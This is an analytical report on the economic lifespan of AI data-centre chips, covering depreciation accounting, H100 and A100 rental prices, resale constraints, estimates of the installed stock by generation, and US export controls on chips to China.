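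A company can change its depreciation schedule without any physical change to its assets. In July 2026 Microsoft lengthened the assumed life of its data-centre buildings from 15 years to 25. A lease that covers most of a building's assumed life counts as capital spending, so fewer leases qualify when that life is longer. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's forecast of its 2026 capital spending fell from $190 billion to $175 billion as a result, while its actual spending didn't change. CFO Dive quoted the company's finance chief, Amy Hood, as expecting only "a minimal benefit" to operating income.

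Still, depreciation schedules could affect how long owners keep their chips, most directly by making managers reluctant to report a loss. If a company scraps a $30,000 chip after four years, it reports a $10,000 loss under a six-year schedule and no loss under a four-year one. The company has already spent the money in both cases, but a manager under the six-year schedule may prefer to keep the chip running to avoid reporting the loss.

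Amazon's behaviour suggests that accounting losses do little to deter the largest companies from retiring equipment early. When it shortened some of its depreciation schedules, it also took a charge of about $920 million for equipment it had decided to retire early, or about 8% of what its cloud business earned in one quarter. The retired equipment probably included few AI chips, if any, since the head of that business said a year later that it had never retired an A100 server. A smaller company with thin profits and nervous lenders might find such a loss much harder to accept.

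Taxes give owners little reason to retire chips on the schedule in their accounts. American tax law sets its own write-off periods, and since 2025 companies have again been able to deduct the full price of such equipment in the first year. A company that has done so gets no further deduction for scrapping a chip and owes tax on the proceeds if it sells one.

The length of loans probably matters more than taxes. Shaping Tomorrow warns that chips used as collateral may lose value faster than the borrower repays the loan, which gives the borrower a strong reason to keep earning money from the chips. If the borrower goes bankrupt, the lender will want to sell them, possibly to a buyer unknown to the manufacturer and the government. Such a sale would make the chips harder to track without reducing the world's computing power.

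Depreciation schedules could have a larger effect by changing how many new chips companies buy. Higher reported profits make it easier to raise money for the next data centre. If regulators or auditors forced companies onto three-year schedules, reported profits would fall, and Shaping Tomorrow raises the concern that investment would fall too. The companies would have as much cash as before, so the drop in investment might be modest. But if they bought fewer new chips, the old ones would keep a larger share of the world's computing power, despite being written off sooner.

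## Rental prices, resale and contracts for old chips

Rental prices are the most direct evidence of a chip's economic life because, unlike depreciation schedules, they reflect what customers will pay to use the chip now. So far, they don't suggest that a chip becomes worthless when its successor arrives. The H100's rent fell mostly before Blackwell chips were common, and it rose again after buyers had switched to them.

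### What an hour on an H100 costs

Cloud companies rent out most of their chips under private contracts of six months or longer, so the prices on their websites can be misleading. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, published in April 2026, introduced a public index of prices for one-year H100 contracts. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers and buyers each month, reports the middle half of the prices, and checks them against real transactions, a few of which it arranges itself. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a broader hourly average of prices from cloud companies and online marketplaces that gives the largest clouds the most weight.

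The last column of the table divides the midpoint of the one-year range by the $0.58 an hour that an H100 costs to run.

| Period | One-year contract, per chip-hour | Composite index | Contract price as a multiple of running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | none | 5.3 |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 | 5.1 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $4.77 | 4.1 |
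| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 | 3.4 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $3.34 | 3.4 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 | 2.9 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 | 4.1 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | none | 4.1 |

The one-year rental price of H100s fell by a third between early 2023 and the end of 2024, when Blackwell still accounted for only a fifth of spending on chips. Cheah, in *$2 H100s*, was already describing a burst rental bubble when Nvidia was just starting to deliver Blackwell to OpenAI. A better chip can't have caused most of the fall, although some buyers may have been waiting for one. A more likely cause is that H100s became plentiful. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, counts more than 300 companies that had begun renting them out.

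Blackwell's share of spending then rose to nearly four-fifths by the end of 2025. According to SemiAnalysis, most people in the industry expected this to push H100 rents down much further, but one-year prices rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. In April 2026, the H100's one-year price was around $2.40, whereas it would have been about $0.92 if rents had fallen in line with the 49% yearly gain in compute per dollar.

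The composite index did not show the recovery, staying between $2.80 and $2.84 from October to March. Providers change their posted prices only occasionally, so in a shortage they run out of chips before they raise prices. By February, H100s for rent without a contract had sold out. SemiAnalysis found that half the providers it asked for 64 Hopper chips had none, and heard of customers subletting parts of their clusters.

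Silicon Data, another company that tracks rents, recorded a similar fall and recovery. Crosley gives its H100 index as $3.06 in September 2024 and $2.36 in June 2025. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, a guide to the index, puts it at $2.10 in December 2025 and about $2.64 in late May 2026. Ornn's competing index was almost the same in May, at $2.63, but only after rising to about $3.20 and dropping sharply, so a sudden move in a single index is weak evidence of a change in the market.

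By October the price had risen a little more. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in deals at neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. The median advertised price was $3.53. Even the lower price was 4.7 times the running cost, although the chip's design was four years old.

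### The A100 and CoreWeave's contract

The A100 rented for $1.35 in December 2025, when the design was more than five years old. Ornn's A100 index rose 20% between March and September 2026. Applying that rise to the December price gives a September rent of about $1.60, though this is only a rough estimate because the December price comes from a different index. That rent is 2.8 times the H100's running cost, and an A100 costs less to run than an H100.

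CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, has rented out A100s under a contract that runs into 2029. Its chief executive, Mike Intrator, disclosed the deal on an investor call in August 2026. Tom's Hardware's report doesn't give the price, the customer or the number of chips, and it is unclear whether the customer can leave early. The contract ends nine years after the A100's launch, but the chips may be less than nine years old by then, since CoreWeave could have installed them well after 2020.

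Still, CoreWeave is very unlikely to have agreed to a price below its running costs, and a customer evidently expects to want A100s for more than two years. Ornn also estimates prices for contracts of different lengths. In August, its three-year A100 price was 84% of its one-month price, which would be about $1.35 an hour if the one-month price was near $1.60. A contract at that price would bring in more than twice the running cost.

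Intrator also said that pricing for earlier generations was "at or above where it was years ago". That is partly true of the H100. The price range for one-year contracts in April 2026 was about the same as in the second quarter of 2024, but well below early 2023. Intrator told CNBC in late 2025 that when a contract for a batch of H100s expired, CoreWeave immediately rented them out again at 95% of the original price. SemiAnalysis heard of similar renewals in early 2026, some at exactly the rate the customer had agreed to two or three years before.

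CoreWeave has a strong interest in persuading people that chips last, because it spreads their cost over six years and has borrowed heavily to buy them. The examples Intrator gives investors are probably among its best contracts, and a company with hundreds of thousands of chips can always find a good one to cite.

CoreWeave's lenders are a better check, because they lose money if the chips stop earning too soon. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that they also agreed to a six-year schedule, with no allowance for resale value at the end. But the lenders' main security is the revenue that customers have already promised, so they are relying on CoreWeave's customers as much as on its chips.

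### Why owners seldom sell

In late 2025, used H100s in their third year sold for less than half the price of new ones, while an H100 rented for $2.10 an hour. Someone who bought a used chip for $15,000 and rented it out constantly would have earned back the price, after running costs, in about 14 months. That price looks too low for a chip with years of use left. Buyers may have expected rents to fall fast, or may have had nowhere to run the chip.

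Cape Fear Advisors favours the second explanation. A hall with power, cooling and fast networking is harder to get than the chips inside it, so an owner whose customer leaves will usually keep the servers in place and look for another customer. Loans also discourage sales. The credit agreements of three cloud companies, CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, forbid them to sell GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. This helps a government trying to find existing chips, because many will stay at known sites at least until their owners have repaid the loans.

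In the CITP note on the small resale market, Kshirsagar challenges Nvidia's argument that old chips will always find buyers. Kshirsagar argues that old chips can keep enough value to justify five- or six-year depreciation schedules only if there are enough buyers, new chips arrive no faster than those buyers can absorb the old ones, and rental prices show strong demand for old chips.

On the first condition, Kshirsagar notes that Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data-centre hardware a year, while most businesses rent AI services and would never buy a used server. The evidence for the second condition comes from electric cars. When Tesla cut its prices, used Teslas lost 25% to 30% of their value in a year, because a new one cost about the same. Nvidia hasn't cut its prices in that way. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) found new H100 cards still listed at $25,000 to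 $35,000 in July 2026, so the list price, at least, had not come down. But a new chip that does more work per dollar also lowers the value of old ones.

The rental evidence was the weakest part of Kshirsagar's argument even in December 2025, when the A100 and H100 were both earning well above their running costs. The A100 rented for 64% as much as the H100, although it had originally cost only about a third as much. Customers were therefore paying more for the older chip, relative to the newer one, than its original price would suggest. Kshirsagar expected a healthy market to reflect the difference in original price, and took the smaller gap in rents as a sign of collapse.

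Rents then rose for most of 2026. That undercuts the third condition as Kshirsagar applied it, but not the point about too many new chips arriving at once, because new chips were in short supply until the autumn.

### Two predictions of a collapse

In March 2025, while trying to sell Blackwell chips, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that once they were shipping in volume "you couldn't give Hoppers away". Eight months later, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, responded to Burry by saying that A100s sold six years earlier were still fully used.

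Huang was nearly right about sales of new Hopper chips. Spending on them fell by 97% in little more than a year, but customers kept renting the ones already installed. A one-year H100 contract cost about $1.95 an hour in the spring of 2025 and $1.70 that October. By March 2026, when Blackwell had been the main product for about a year, the price had risen above $2.30.

Chris Brightman, the chief executive of the investment firm Research Affiliates, similarly estimates that AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years (Tully, 2026, *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race*). In this account, an H100 earns its owner a profit of $36,000 in its second year but loses more than $4,400 in its fourth, and does worse after that.

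Brightman's test is stricter than the retirement rule because it requires a chip to cover its purchase price, spread over several years, and its cost of capital, as well as its running costs. If the $4,400 loss includes $5,000 for a sixth of a $30,000 purchase price, the chip still brings in $600 more than it costs to run, or more than that if the loss also includes a charge for capital. A sensible owner would therefore leave it on.

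Rents in 2026 were also much higher than such a loss implies. An H100 bought in early 2023 was in its fourth year when the price of a one-year rental reached $2.35 an hour. Over a full year, that rent would leave about $15,500 after running costs, or $10,500 after subtracting another $5,000 for depreciation. Brightman's estimate could still be right for chips bought in 2026, because their buyers paid shortage prices and may end up renting them out in a glut.

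Tully also reports Brightman's view that only about a third of the large cloud companies' spending adds capacity, and the rest replaces worn or outdated equipment. That would follow if chips lasted three years, but it is hard to reconcile with Amazon never having retired an A100 server.

### Open models on older chips

Ornn's September 2026 study makes the most detailed case that old chips will keep earning money. It starts with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run them. A company running one of these models can choose the cheapest chip for the job, whereas a closed model's developer decides which hardware it runs on.

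Ornn first compared eleven open models with eight closed ones on a standard index of intelligence. The cheapest open model did a task for roughly a fifth of the cost of a closed model with a matching score, though closed models were cheaper at some scores and no open model matched the best closed ones. Ornn then divided each chip's rent on 1 September by published measurements of how much text the chip can produce. It did this for Llama-2-70B, an old design that uses all 70 billion of its parameters for every token, and for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses only 5.1 billion.

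| Model and use | A100 | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, full use | $0.12 | $0.27 | $0.35 | $0.15 |
| gpt-oss-120b, ordinary use | $0.29 | $0.64 | $0.98 | $0.47 |
| Llama-2-70B, full use | $0.28 | $0.26 | $0.32 | $0.16 |
| Llama-2-70B, ordinary use | $0.75 | $0.68 | $0.81 | $0.39 |

The figures cover only the chip's rent per million output tokens. Full use means the chip works through a queue without a break, while ordinary use allows for users who want prompt answers. On gpt-oss-120b, the A100 had the lowest cost per token of the four chips, lower even than the B200, which came out four years later.

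Differences in software setup may explain much of that result. gpt-oss-120b uses a fourteenth as many parameters per token as Llama-2-70B, so it should be far cheaper to run. It cost less than half as much on the A100 but about the same on the H100 and B200, which suggests that the testers had not tuned those two chips well for it. Ornn acknowledges that the A100 and H100 figures for gpt-oss-120b come from different outside tests, and that it estimated the A100 figures for Llama-2-70B.

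The choice of models also favours older hardware, because both are far smaller than Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-parameter model on which Hopper chips did badly. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* therefore supports only the narrower claim that a smaller model that uses few of its parameters at a time can run cheaply on an A100. Such a setup suits plenty of useful work, especially batch jobs and long-running agents whose owners don't mind waiting.

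Ornn's contract prices suggest that H100s may still be worth running in 2031. A five-year A100 contract costs 80% as much per hour as a one-month contract, compared with 60% for the H100, 54% for the B200 and 44% for the H200. From these prices, Ornn calculates that the implied H100 rent in the fourth and fifth years is 47% of the one-month price. At a rent of $2.74 an hour, that is about $1.29 between 2029 and 2031, more than twice the running cost. If compute per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, the H100's rent would instead fall to about a fifth of its present level by then, less than the chip costs to run.

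But these long-term prices are analysts' estimates, and nobody has to honour them. Ornn sells price data, including such forecasts, and would gain from an active trade in old chips' computing time. It is careful not to claim that open models caused the share of listed A100s with a customer to rise to 90%.

### How much of the price is scarcity

A shortage of new chips explains most of the H100's current rent. A GB200 costs a large cloud company $1.86 an hour to own and does about two and a half times as much arithmetic as an H100. If anyone could rent a GB200 at cost, an H100 would be worth about $0.74 an hour for work that depends on arithmetic, such as training. H100s currently rent for $2.74 an hour, so scarcity accounts for roughly three-quarters of the price. At $0.74, an H100 would still narrowly cover its running cost, but an A100, which is about a third as fast, would earn around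 $0.25 an hour on the same work and probably wouldn't cover its running cost.

Rising memory prices worsened the shortage in early 2026. SemiAnalysis estimates that some kinds of memory were heading for four to five times the previous year's price. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, so some cloud companies delayed or cancelled new data centres. AI companies also renewed leases on old H100s and H200s, which kept those chips off the market.

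The price gap between short and long contracts may also reflect scarcity, but it is harder to interpret because a five-year price also covers later years, when compute will be cheaper. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months at about $40 million a year per megawatt, and the five-year deals it examined, at several companies, at $9.7 million to $18.7 million. At a 49% yearly gain, a fair five-year price would be 43% of today's price even without a shortage. Only the lowest five-year price, about a quarter of the short-term price, is clear evidence of a large premium for getting chips immediately.

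Power is also scarce, but this supports demand for old chips less than their owners suggest. When H100s rent for $2.74 an hour, the owner of a full data centre would gain by replacing them with GB200s if each GB200 earned at least $5.56 an hour. In late November 2026, SpaceX was asking $10 to $12 an hour for Blackwell chips in small clusters, even after a price cut. At those rents, owners should be replacing H100s as fast as they can get and cool the new chips. If new chips became plentiful while power stayed scarce, many old chips would be replaced, except in buildings that can't support the newest racks.

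Demand for running models would probably continue if the chip shortage ended. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports Alpine Macro's view that the latest hardware helps with this work but often isn't essential, so a larger number of old chips can be used instead. Strong demand keeps old chips in use, but their price would still fall to the cost of getting the same output from new chips once supply caught up.

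The rent at which an A100 matches a B200's cost per token depends heavily on the AI model it runs. If B200 rents halved from their September level, an A100 running gpt-oss-120b at full use would have to rent for about $1.00 an hour, which would still cover its running costs. Running Llama-2-70B, it would have to rent for about $0.46 an hour, which would leave little or nothing after running costs.

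Speed gains from better software would also last, since owners keep them when chips become plentiful. Alpine Macro estimates that software updates have made the A100 two to three times as fast as at launch. This does little to support the A100's rental price, because new chips get updates too, but an owner that uses the chips for its own work gets the full benefit.

The rental market may already be weakening. In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and that Ornn's index for the H200 had fallen 16% since early November. The index for the newer B300 had fallen 24% since mid-October, so customers weren't simply switching from old chips to new ones. JPMorgan expects AI chip shipments to grow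 from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, which would test demand for old chips much more than 2026 did.

Rents would have to fall a long way before owners started switching chips off. SpaceX offered Anthropic's H200s to new tenants at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate. An H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, and it costs about as much to run. Even the discounted rent is more than eight times that running cost. It is also well above the $2.74 an hour that the older H100s rented for in October. The two prices come from different sources, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that customers pay a good deal more for the better memory.

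## Counts of the installed stock

Owners have little reason to switch off working chips, since the chips still rent for well above their running costs. If old chips matter less than they did, most of the change must come from dilution by newer chips. Counts of the installed stock support this, but they also show that a generation's share can collapse while its total computing power hardly changes.

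### Nvidia's chips by generation

In February 2025 Epoch AI estimated how much computing power each generation of Nvidia's data-centre chips had supplied in every quarter since 2017. Nvidia doesn't publish a full breakdown of its sales by chip, so Epoch AI divided the company's revenue among the generations in the proportions it found in a list of known clusters, which covers about a fifth of the total. The table gives the results in H100-equivalents, with each generation's share in brackets.

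| Generation | Early 2020 | Late 2022 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | 65,000 (96%) | 110,000 (12%) | 82,000 (2%) |
| Ampere | none | 750,000 (87%) | 830,000 (21%) |
| Hopper | none | none | 3.0 million (77%) |

Volta went from nearly all of Nvidia's installed stock to almost none of it in less than five years. Yet Volta chips supplied more computing power at the end of that period than at the beginning, and only about a quarter less than at their peak. Ampere's share fell by three-quarters in two years, entirely because of growth in the stock of Hopper chips, while Ampere's computing power rose by about a tenth.

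Epoch AI's estimate of Volta's decline depends on how it accounts for retired chips. It removes a cluster's chips when the owner is known to have replaced them. It also assumes that chips fail after five years on average, a midpoint between the lifetimes implied by failure records from Titan and from Meta's Llama 3 training run.

The published figures for each generation don't seem to include those assumed failures. Pascal's computing power stays exactly the same from the third quarter of 2018 to the end of 2024, which couldn't happen if most chips died within six or seven years. A five-year average life would also have removed about half of the Volta chips by late 2024, but the recorded fall is only about a quarter. That fall all came in the first nine months of 2023, so it probably reflects a few data centres changing their chips. Epoch AI acknowledges that it is harder to notice a cluster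 going offline than a new one starting up. Nobody has counted the true loss, which could well be larger than a quarter.

### The stock in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated sales since 2022, also covers chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It doesn't subtract retired chips, on the grounds that the last two years of sales would dominate the total even if chips lasted forever. This is reasonable for estimating the total, but the database can't be used to work out how many A100s are still running.

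Epoch AI's quarterly estimates show that the five companies had sold 16.5 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2025. Nvidia's chips made up just under two-thirds of that total. Nvidia's chips look much older when each chip counts equally than when they are weighted by computing power.

| Nvidia generation | Share of computing power sold, 2022 to September 2025 | Share of chips sold |
|---|---|---|
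| Ampere | 3% | 11% |
| Hopper | 43% | 64% |
| Blackwell | 54% | 25% |

Adding the Ampere chips that Nvidia sold in 2020 and 2021 would raise that generation's 3% to about 5%. Hopper's share of the chips is large partly because it includes 1.5 million weak H20s. Even so, three of every four chips predate Blackwell. The first column is the better guide for a government that wants to know how much computing power is old, but the second is closer to the mix of chips that inspectors have to find and check.

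The stock looks slightly younger in Nvidia's figures. Its chief executive said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, not counting China, whereas Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Using Nvidia's numbers would raise Blackwell's share of the computing power that month from 56% to about 62%.

Epoch AI found in November 2026 that computing capacity had risen 2.6-fold in a year, which would put the installed stock at about 43 million H100-equivalents by September 2026. Shipments of Google's TPUs grew at a similar rate, reaching 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, 2.5 times as much as a year earlier.

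Hopper chips made up 56% of all the AI computing power sold from 2022 to the end of 2024. Their share of the total sold since 2022 fell to 28% by September 2025, and would have been about 11% by September 2026, assuming that Nvidia sold few more. Every extra million H200s would add about two percentage points. Over the same period, rent rose for the H100, the Hopper chip that had been the standard AI chip.

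### How fast sales are growing

How quickly this happens depends on the growth factor, G, which is the computing power of chips sold in one year divided by that of chips sold the year before. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that G had been about 2.5 since 2024. Its earlier estimate was 3.3.

The two estimates differ mainly because the earlier one includes the boom that followed ChatGPT and the newer one leaves it out. Sales of computing power grew about sixfold in 2023, as Nvidia began delivering H100s in volume, and the earlier estimate came from fitting a single trend to all the data from 2022 onwards.

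Gaps in the data also pushed the earlier figure up. AMD, Amazon and Huawei enter the database only in 2024, so their earlier sales are counted as zero. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates give these makers 25% of the computing power sold in early 2024, though it judged the effect minimal because they supplied less than 10% of production at that time. If their share had been about 25% since 2022, the fitted growth would have been closer to 3.0.

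Growth may still be slowing. Sales in the third quarter of 2025 were 2.9 times those of a year before, so an average of 2.5 since 2024 implies a weaker 2026. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a slowdown, but it is not statistically significant. Any slowdown could also be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

G is the product of growth in spending and growth in compute per dollar. The largest cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49, for the 49% yearly gain in compute per dollar, gives a G of 2.5. Measured in logarithms, more than half of that growth comes from higher spending rather than better chips. This counts against the claim that old chips stop mattering because new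 designs are so much better. If spending stopped growing and chips kept improving at the same pace, G would fall to 1.49.

### The arithmetic of dilution

If sales have been growing by a factor of G each year for a long time and nobody retires a chip, the whole stock grows by G each year too. The stock of n years ago was therefore G^(−n) times as large as today's. All of those chips are still running and all are now more than n years old, so their share of today's stock is:

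share older than n years = G^(−n)

At a G of 2.5, chips more than one year old make up 40% of the stock, chips more than two years old make up 16%, and chips more than three years old make up 6%.

| Age of chip | Formula, G = 2.5 | September 2025 | September 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over one year | 40% | 30% | 38% |
| Over two years | 16% | 6% | 12% |
| Over three years | 6% | 1% | 2% |

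The actual stock is younger than the formula predicts because sales grew faster in 2023 and 2024. But it is getting older as that boom recedes, and if G stays at 2.5, the figures in the last two columns will keep moving towards those in the first. Including Nvidia chips from before 2022, which the database omits, would add about two percentage points to each figure for 2025 and about one to each for 2026. If every chip takes three months to go into service, old chips' share of the computing power actually running is about a quarter higher; for example, 12% becomes 15%.

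The formula also helps assess the two earlier estimates of turnover, which were over a year for new chips to become a large fraction of all compute and four years for enough of them to be in place. If every new chip had a control feature from a certain date and sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chips with the feature would make up 60% of the stock after one year and 97% after four. Both estimates are therefore plausible, and which one to use depends on how much uncontrolled compute a government can tolerate.

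Now suppose that every chip leaves service at age L. Chips older than L drop out of both the old stock and the total, so the share becomes:

share older than n years = (G^(−n) − G^(−L)) / (1 − G^(−L))

When sales are flat, this reduces to (L − n)/L. The next table gives the share of chips over two years old.

| Yearly growth in computing power sold | Chips last three years | Chips last six years | Chips last forever |
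|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold, as now | 10% | 16% | 16% |
| 1.49-fold, if spending stops growing | 21% | 40% | 45% |
| None | 33% | 67% | rises towards 100% |

At present growth, doubling the life of a chip from three years to six adds only six percentage points, and an unlimited life adds almost nothing more. Epoch AI's tests of its Nvidia series also showed a small effect. Raising the average life from three years to nine left the stock growing 2.3-fold a year and increased the total only from about 3 million to 4 million H100-equivalents.

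The argument between Burry and the cloud companies over whether chips last three years or six therefore has little bearing on how much of today's stock is old. It matters much more when sales are flat, because doubling chip life then raises the old share from a third to two-thirds. Anyone who relies on dilution is relying on sales continuing to grow. At 2.5-fold annual growth, an existing stock shrinks to a tenth of the total in two and a half years, and at 1.49-fold that takes almost six.

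### Share or size

A small share of an enormous stock can still be a lot of computing power. The largest publicly known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. The table shows how long various stocks of old chips would take to perform that many operations if the chips averaged 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

| Stock | H100-equivalents | Days to match Grok 4's training |
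|---|---|---|
| All Volta chips in late 2024 | 82,000 | 180 |
| All Ampere chips in late 2024 | 830,000 | 18 |
| All chips sold from 2022 to September 2023 | 1.0 million | 14 |
| All chips sold from 2022 to September 2024 | 5.0 million | 3 |

No one could do this in practice, because it would mean gathering and linking every old chip in the world, and a V100 has too little memory to be much use for a modern model. But a tenth of the chips sold by September 2023 would need less than five months. All the chips sold by then are only about 2% of the present stock, yet they have ten times the computing power OpenAI had for all its work at the end of 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says that a million H100-equivalents could support dozens of GPT-4-size training runs at once.

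Grok 4 came out in 2025, and the largest training runs are probably much bigger by now. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, twice as fast as sales. An old stock of chips therefore falls behind the frontier even faster than its share of the total shrinks, though it doesn't fall behind a fixed level of capability.

| What a government measures | Old stock's value after two years, as a percentage of its value today |
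|---|---|
| Share of the world's computing power, at G = 2.5 | 16% |
| Size relative to the largest training run, growing fivefold a year | 4% |
| Operations per second, if 1% of chips fail each year | 98% |
| Operations per second, adjusted for a threefold yearly fall in the compute a given capability needs | about 880% |

The first two rows measure a lead over rivals, and they support the claim about obsolescence. The last two rows are relevant to a fixed danger threshold. Relative to such a threshold, old chips become more of a problem each year, and threefold is the low end of Barnett's range.

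The rate in the second row also can't last, because the compute a lab uses can't outgrow the world's supply forever. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, if two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, they would reach about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the stock, and old chips would fall behind the frontier at the slower rate in the first row.

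### Who has the old chips

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. A government that wants a list of existing chips could therefore cover most of the stock by asking these five companies, which are all subject to American law.

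However, the older part of the stock is more widely spread. The 37% that other owners held in early 2024 was about 900,000 H100-equivalents. These owners include smaller cloud companies, Chinese firms and a large group that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* labels "Other". Its figures for China also leave out smuggled chips, the ones a government would most want to find.

The companies that own AI chips often aren't the ones using them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all their computing power. The five leading AI developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, less than half of what was operating. The rest went to uses such as open-weight models, the recommendation systems behind social media feeds, and models for biology and robotics. Owners could switch much of this compute to training a frontier model.

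Leading developers' chips tend to be newer than average. OpenAI's computing power rose from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, so at most 22% of the 2025 total was more than a year old, compared with about a third worldwide. A control on new chips would affect a company growing that fast sooner than anyone else.

Chips from before 2024 are also mostly in data centres that are small by today's standards. In August 2024 the largest AI data centre, a Google site, had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. That was about 2% of all the computing power sold since the start of 2022. The computing power of the largest site has since doubled every seven months. An inspectorate that searched only for the biggest sites would therefore miss most of these older chips.

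Public records identify very few of these clusters. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which compiles disclosures about individual systems, lists 41,208 A100s as of July 2026. Nvidia sold about a million A100s and A800s (the version for China) in 2022 alone, so the index covers at most about 4% of them. It lists about 461,000 H100s and close relatives, roughly a tenth of sales. Many of the unlisted chips are held by big cloud providers, which don't publish how many of each model they have but could report this to a government that required it. The original buyer's records may not help with chips that have since changed hands.

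Published research still relies heavily on old chips. Air Street Press counts how often AI papers mention each chip, and projects its 2026 figures from the first five months of the year. Six years after its release, the A100 remains the most cited, at about 15,300 mentions, level with 2025. Mentions of the H100 and H200 more than doubled to about 9,800, while Blackwell had only about 900. Papers appear months after the work, and the largest companies publish little, so the count reflects university research more than frontier research. Still, some of the methods that reduce the compute a model needs come from this kind of research. The V100 may indicate how long researchers will keep using the A100. Its mentions fell by 34% in 2026, nine years after its release and soon after Nvidia dropped it from new versions of CUDA.

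## What export restrictions on China have shown

Old AI chips become a smaller share of the total stock only where new ones keep arriving. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the supply of new chips to China, while Chinese companies have kept using the chips they already owned. These controls are the closest thing to a test of what happens when a government limits new supply but leaves the existing stock alone. The test is imperfect because Chinese developers found several other ways to get new chips.

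### Four years of changing rules

At first, the US government would set a performance limit, Nvidia would design a chip just below it for Chinese customers, and the government would tighten the limit.

| Date | What the United States did | Effect on Nvidia's sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted chips that combined high speed with fast links | Ended sales of the A100 and H100, which Nvidia replaced with the A800 and H800 |
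| October 2023 | Dropped the test of link speed | Ended sales of the A800 and H800, which Nvidia replaced with the much slower H20 |
| April 2025 | Blocked the H20 | Stopped sales for three months, until the government changed its mind |
| January 2026 | Began to consider H200 exports case by case | Led to the first deliveries in August |
| November 2026 | Extended licensing to data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | None directly, as Nvidia had just stopped shipping H200s |

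The first rule barely reduced the arithmetic speed of the chips that Chinese companies could buy. The A800 and H800 calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data with neighbouring chips more slowly. A company that stocked up on H800s before October 2023 had chips nearly as good as any in the world. The H20 was much slower, with about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes the Trump administration's 2025 reversal on that chip as quiet.

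The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. They also need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million trillion bit-operations a second, or about 760 H100s.

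This rule goes further than a control on new production because it also applies when a data centre that already has the chips starts serving Chinese companies on that scale. Data centres that were doing so before the rule have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also formally cancels most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced.

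### The fight over the H200

Nvidia was already selling Blackwell chips when the argument over exporting the H200 to China began. If chips a generation old were nearly worthless, neither the US nor the Chinese government would have had much reason to contest their sale.

President Trump said in 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia had to send the chips through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff. Opponents in Washington wanted to deprive Chinese labs of computing power, while Huang argued that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

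Nvidia's H200 chips were slow to reach China even after the US approved sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed staff to approve sales faster. But in July Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached China, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). China also slowed the trade by requiring its own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

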